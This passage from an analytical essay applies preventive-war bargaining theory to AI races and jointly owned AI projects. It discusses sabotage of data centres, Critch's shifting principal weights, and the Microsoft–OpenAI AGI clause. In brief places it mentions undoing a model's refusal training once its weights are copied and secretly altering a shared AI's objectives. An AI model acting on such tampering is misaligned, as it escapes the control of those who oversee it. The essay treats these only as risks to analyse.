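Threats of sabotage are also less likely to deter AI projects than nuclear weapons programmes. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state that expects an attack does not arm, because it would waste its investment. Companies, however, build data centres largely to make money, so they have a reason to continue even if a rival is likely to stop them before they reach superintelligence. To deter them, a threat would have to put their existing business at risk, and the United States or China might well treat an attack on that business as an act of war.

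### How much time an attack would gain

Recent measurements suggest that even a short delay could matter. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the "time horizon" of AI models is doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In March 2025 it was about an hour, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. At that pace, a country that lost six months would fall behind on this measure by a factor of about three, and one that lost a year by a factor of about ten.

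Rapid progress strengthens the motive to attack, as Levy's list predicts, because it leaves less time to catch up or find allies. But it also leaves less time to decide whether to attack. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations discussed the Chinese bomb for about twenty months before deciding not to attack alone. If METR's trend continued for that long, time horizons would grow almost fiftyfold. METR also reports that the models are becoming harder to measure. A foreign intelligence agency will have even more trouble assessing secret models than specialists have with models they can use.

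METR's tasks mostly involve software, so its results do not measure military or economic power. Mueller wrote in 2025 that he did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and that armies and economies would then need more than a few years to adopt it fully. METR's findings of November 2026 cast some doubt on his date, but they provide little evidence about how quickly armies and economies would adopt AGI. The motive for a preventive attack depends on how quickly AI changes what each side could win by fighting, and this change could take much longer than improving the models.

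How long an attack delays a project also depends on what survives it. Delaney notes that computing power is concentrated enough to be vulnerable today, but that a country could move its work to protected or scattered sites. Most of the people who know how to build AI would survive, as Iraq's nuclear scientists did in 1981, and developers can keep copies of finished models elsewhere. An AI project might also continue in secret after an attack, as Iraq's nuclear programme did.

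Several RAND analysts therefore propose reducing what a rival would gain from an attack. Burdette and Demelash favour dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) puts such resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down. Mazarr would add formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI projects. Delaney points out that supporters of deterrence by sabotage might instead prefer isolated data centres that a rival could damage without killing many people, and security loose enough for each side to see what the other is doing.

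Even a successful attack might not help the attacker for long if the rival retaliated. If China set the American programme back by six months and the United States did the same to China's, the gap between them would stay about the same.

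## What the record implies for parties that share an AI

Firms or states that fear losing an AI race to each other could build one system together instead. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes that states invest in a joint project, vote according to their stakes and agree not to train the most advanced AI anywhere else. Critch (2017) argues in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that if two nations can't agree on what a shared system should do, they may rush to build separate ones and have less time to make either safe.

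Like a peace settlement, an agreement about whose interests an AI serves can break down when one party expects to lose power. Suppose two firms have an equal say over an AI, and one expects that in two years the other will no longer need its money, data or chips. The first firm can wait and accept a smaller say, or act while it still has an equal one.

### What striking first would mean

The declining party can act without violence. It can leave and take its staff, money and chips to another project. It can stay but withhold computing power, which, like an oil embargo, puts pressure on the other partners only until they find another supplier. It can take a copy of the model. Or it can use its remaining votes and technical access to force an early change to the AI's objectives.

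Forcing a change of objectives most resembles a preventive war, because it is an attempt to stop the shift in influence itself. A party that leaves or takes a copy mainly secures what it has now, and a copy would soon fall behind the newest models.

Taking a copy of a shared AI has no good military equivalent. The original stays where it was, so the other partners may not notice. The copy also doesn't have to serve the interests the partners agreed on. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests.

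A partner can do any of these things for other reasons, such as a quarrel over money. These actions are preventive only if the partner takes them because it expects to lose influence later.

### How much a strike costs

The low rate at which declining states attack may be a poor guide to how often a partner would leave a joint AI project. War is rare partly because it is ruinous, and a declining state that starts one may lose its army, its cities or its government. Leaving a joint project may set a firm back only a few months of work and some legal fees.

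France left NATO's military command in 1966 and Britain left the European Union in 2020, both peacefully. Fear of decline was not the main reason for either exit, so these cases show only that governments will consider leaving a shared institution over disputes that would not justify a war.

Leaving an AI project is hard if each partner depends on something that only the other can supply, such as chips or a particular research team. Partners can also make leaving harder on purpose. Forethought's proposed ban on training elsewhere would do this, because a state that left would have to break the ban or go without advanced AI.

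This condition makes defection more likely than it is among states, probably by a wide margin. There is good evidence that it makes defection more likely, since the bargaining models predict this and students in the Nanjing experiment attacked far more often when fighting destroyed less. There is hardly any evidence about how much more likely, because there are too few joint AI projects to estimate it.

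### A division built into the AI

The earlier two-year example, with its invented numbers, extends easily to a shared AI. In it, a strike destroys 10 percent of the value and is worth 1.44 to the declining party, while the best peace the rising party can credibly offer is worth 1.28.

Now suppose that the parties build a rule into the AI that gives the declining party 0.8 of the benefits in each year. The rule survives into the second year with probability *e*. If it fails, the rising party uses its new strength and leaves the declining party 0.28. Peace is then worth

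0.8 + 0.8*e* + 0.28(1 − *e*) = 1.08 + 0.52*e*

to the declining party. This is at least 1.44 if *e* is at least 0.36 ÷ 0.52, or about 0.69. The rising party benefits too. If *e* is 0.7, it can expect about 0.56 over the two years, compared with 0.36 if its partner strikes. In the second year, however, it could raise its share from 0.2 to 0.72 by getting rid of the rule, so it will have a strong reason to try.

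The required probability depends heavily on how much a strike destroys. The last column of the table shows a different rule, which gives the declining party everything in the first year and 0.8 in the second.

| Share of the value a strike destroys | Survival chance needed if the declining party gets 0.8 each year | Survival chance needed if it gets everything, then 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 60% |
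| 5% | 86% | 50% |
| 10% | 69% | 31% |
| 20% | 27% | None |

If leaving destroyed nothing, preventing defection would require the rule that gives 0.8 each year to be certain to survive. The less leaving destroys, the more tempting defection becomes and the harder it is to prevent by building promises into the AI. Compensating the declining party early helps a great deal, because the parties then depend less on a rule that may fail.

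Even 69 percent may be hard to achieve. Developers often fail to make an AI refuse requests reliably, and a rule that holds in one model also has to hold in the models that replace it. If the parties released five new versions before the second year, each release would need about a 93 percent chance of preserving the rule. Patell and Guest suggest that an AI might help build a successor only if the successor keeps the guarantee. They warn that such a system would be very difficult to build. They also warn that it would be dangerous if it worked, because developers need to be able to correct mistakes in an AI's goals, and because someone could use the same method to make bad goals permanent.

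### The size and speed of the shift

Power shifts between the owners of a shared AI when a split would leave one of them much better or much worse off than it would have earlier. An improvement in the AI does not by itself cause such a shift, because both owners gain if both can still use it.

Power can shift suddenly between parties that share an AI. A partner that pays for training has a lot of influence until it has spent the money, but afterwards the others have the model and may not need a second payment. Economists call this a hold-up problem. A partner that supplies the chips is safer, since the AI needs chips to run as well as to train, but this partner also loses influence if the others find another supplier. A contract can also cause a sudden shift by ending a partner's rights on a particular day.

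Partners can often foresee shifts in power between them, and Powell's model predicts a breakdown when such a shift is larger than what they would save by staying together. A shared AI project probably has more of these shifts than a rivalry between economies, where the balance of power usually takes decades to change. This makes defection more likely, though perhaps no more likely than an attack on a state about to get its first nuclear weapon. The evidence is thin. Researchers have measured how fast AI models improve, but nobody has measured how fast influence moves between a model's owners.

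### What partners can see

Joint owners of an AI should be able to monitor each other more closely than rival states can. They may have staff in the same building, shared training records and a right to inspect the computers. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a party will not secretly prepare a shift in power if the others are likely enough to catch it, so this access should make such attempts rarer.

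But the access usually covers only the shared project. To be sure a partner was not preparing to leave, the others would also have to know it had no secret AI elsewhere. Patell and Guest, who discuss the same problem between states, think ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. It is also difficult to confirm that a known system has no hidden bias toward one side, especially if its developer wants to protect trade secrets.

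Competing firms have struggled to agree on much less than sharing an AI. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies dropped a plan to test each other's models after it had reached the contract stage. They did not own an AI together, so this is only indirect evidence about parties that do.

Better visibility probably makes slow, open preparations for leaving a shared AI arrangement rarer than secret arming is among states. It does much less to prevent a partner from copying the AI model or quietly altering its objectives, which may take only a few people and leave nothing an outsider could photograph. The evidence for both judgements is weak and comes mostly from models of arms programmes.

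### Courts and hostages

Courts regularly hold companies to their contracts, but they can't force a great power to keep a promise. If the rising party's promise is enforceable, the declining party has less reason to act early. This is the strongest reason to expect firms to defect less often than the bargaining models predict, and there is plenty of evidence from ordinary business that enforceable contracts make long-term investments possible.

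Contracts deserve less confidence when they concern a powerful AI. A lawsuit can take years. A judge can forbid a firm to use a stolen model but can't be certain that the firm has deleted every copy. And damages, like the penalties for a state that breaks its promise, may matter little to a firm that AI has made enormously rich.

States would have to create their own enforcement. Patell and Guest consider an escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if its owner keeps a promise. Money works badly, because the owner can keep the promise until it gets the money back and then break it. Computer chips might work better. The owner could house them in another country and use them remotely for as long as it liked, while the host could seize or destroy them if the owner broke the promise.

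Joint owners could each leave chips with the others in this way, but a state with a powerful AI might take its chips back by force. Patell and Guest call the mechanism speculative. So outside enforcement does not make defection by states rarer than war, unless they first build something that does not yet exist.

### Alternatives to striking

A declining state can arm, find allies, make concessions or wait. A declining partner has further choices, and an especially useful one is to own shares in the rising party. A firm that holds a quarter of its partner's stock gains when the partner grows, even if the firm loses its say over the AI. A state can't buy a quarter of a rival, and the rival may not keep a promise of future payments.

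A partner that could easily build its own AI has less to fear from losing influence over the shared one, but it also loses less by leaving, so it may leave over a small disagreement. Alternatives like this probably make hostile acts such as theft rarer among firms than attacks are among states, and make a peaceful exit more likely. The main evidence for this, apart from general business experience, is the case of Microsoft and OpenAI.

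### Shifts that the parties agree to in advance

Some joint owners plan for a shift in power. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends copying Intelsat, which states founded in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. The American share was about 61 percent at first. Under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, each member's share followed its use of the system, and by the mid-1980s the American share had fallen to roughly a quarter. The United States did not leave, although in 1984 it decided to allow private American satellites to compete with Intelsat. The decline was slow and followed a formula the members had agreed on, so a shift in power within a shared AI project would probably be harder to manage.

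Critch proved that an efficient AI may have to shift influence between its principals even if nobody's strength changes. "Efficient" here means Pareto optimal: no other way of running the AI would make one principal better off without making another worse off, when each judges by its own beliefs. An older theorem, by the economist John Harsanyi, implies that if the principals share the same beliefs, an efficient AI gives each one's interests a fixed weight. Critch showed that fixed weights are generally not efficient if the principals disagree about what will happen. The weight of principal *j* should instead be proportional to

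*w*ⱼ × *p*ⱼ

where *w*ⱼ is the weight it starts with and *p*ⱼ is the probability that its beliefs gave to everything the AI has since observed. The AI also uses each principal's own beliefs to judge which actions are good for that principal.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both prefer the second policy, though neither cares about the colour.

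With equal starting weights, a red cake raises Alice's weight from 50 to 90 percent. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 on the robot's scale, while splitting it scores 20. Fixed weights would not produce this policy, because they would give the robot no reason to treat a red cake differently from a green one.

The shift can become extreme. Suppose one principal gives a 60 percent chance to each of ten separate events, the other gives each a 40 percent chance, and all ten happen. If the first principal began with half the weight, it would end with about 98 percent.

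Such a shift differs from the ones that cause preventive wars. In Powell's model both sides know who will become weaker, whereas in Critch's each principal expects to gain because it trusts its own forecasts. Alice and Bob each expect their own weight to rise to 82 percent on average. Neither has a preventive motive at the start, and the bet makes sharing the robot more attractive than an equal split would.

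When Bob sees a red cake, he has lost the bet and would like to stop the robot and insist on half. If the loser can always do this, the bet is worthless and both are back to 20. Critch and Russell (2017) therefore say in *Servant of Many Masters* that the approach could help negotiations succeed if the principals remain willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled. A principal that has lost several bets may also stop trusting its own forecasts and expect to lose more. It then has an ordinary preventive motive to leave while it still has some weight.

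The theorem assumes that the principals know one another's beliefs and choose the AI's policy once. Critch and Russell leave for later work the case where principals keep some control over the AI afterwards, which matters most for defection. Critch also notes that the theorem does not account for how well each party could do alone, and that a party might lie about its beliefs or alternatives to get a better deal. The result is therefore good evidence that a fair bargain can include large shifts in influence, but not that real parties would accept those shifts when they came.

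### Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

Microsoft could foresee a sudden loss of rights in its partnership with OpenAI, because its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the arrangement to 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI offered to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

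This made the definition of AGI very important. OpenAI's charter described it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement. According to a December 2024 press report that Willison quotes, the companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

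Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, was the declining party. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, which observers saw as leverage over Microsoft, and that Microsoft was reportedly worried about a premature declaration. Windows Central mentions claims that OpenAI had planned to declare AGI early, based on a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Whether or not those claims are true, Microsoft faced a large, sudden shift in power that OpenAI could choose to cause.

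Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their agreement, although the simplest bargaining model alone would suggest that Microsoft might cut off computing power or try to force a break while OpenAI still depended on it. On 28 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and would include models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would still end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

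Microsoft also received a stake of roughly 27 percent in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, and the freedom to pursue AGI alone or with others. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft supported OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

These terms reduced the preventive motive. The panel made it harder for OpenAI to cause a shift simply by announcing AGI. With the licence, Microsoft would lose less from a real breakthrough, and with its shares it would profit from one. However, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft and some exclusive rights would still have ended with AGI, so a smaller shift remained.

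OpenAI, the rising party, started the next serious dispute in February 2026 by signing agreements with Amazon, including one to offer Frontier, its platform for AI agents, through Amazon's cloud. Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026) says that Microsoft was considering a lawsuit because its contract with OpenAI required customers to reach OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, Azure. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, "We will sue them if they breach it" (quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal*, 2026).

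Microsoft did not sue, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). On 27 April, less than six weeks after the report, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms. OpenAI could now sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft kept its licence until 2032, but other companies could have one too. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Decoder both conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

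The new terms depend on dates rather than on a disputed event that one side could hurry along. Giving up exclusivity was a real loss for Microsoft, but it knows years in advance what it will lose next and when. A known date can still give a party reason to act before it arrives, but it also leaves plenty of time to find a substitute or renegotiate.

The October terms lasted six months, although parts of them were meant to run until the 2030s. *e* measures whether a division survives when one party wants to escape it. Here both parties agreed to the change, so the early end of the terms does not by itself show that *e* is low for contracts about AI. How freely Microsoft agreed is unclear, since it may have accepted worse terms because suing its main AI supplier would have been costly.

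Both companies still have a great deal to lose from a break, and Microsoft's losses would go far beyond legal fees. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports an analysis of Microsoft's filings that attributes around 70 percent of its AI revenue to OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) cites the company's quarterly filing, which shows that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026, or about 11 percent of its total revenue.

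The case is encouraging evidence about firms that have enforceable contracts, a stake in each other's success and an expensive exit, but weaker evidence about joint control of an AI. The announced terms cover money, licences and computing power, not whose interests the models serve. Nobody has declared AGI under the contract, so it is unknown whether Microsoft would accept losing its rights or whether OpenAI would respect the panel's decision.

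Each company has also been reducing its dependence on the other. OpenAI has a second large backer in Amazon, which completed a $50 billion investment by the end of July and owns roughly 5 percent of OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes Microsoft building its own frontier models by June, and *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026) reports that it released more in November. These investments protect each company if the other leaves, but they also make it easier to leave first.
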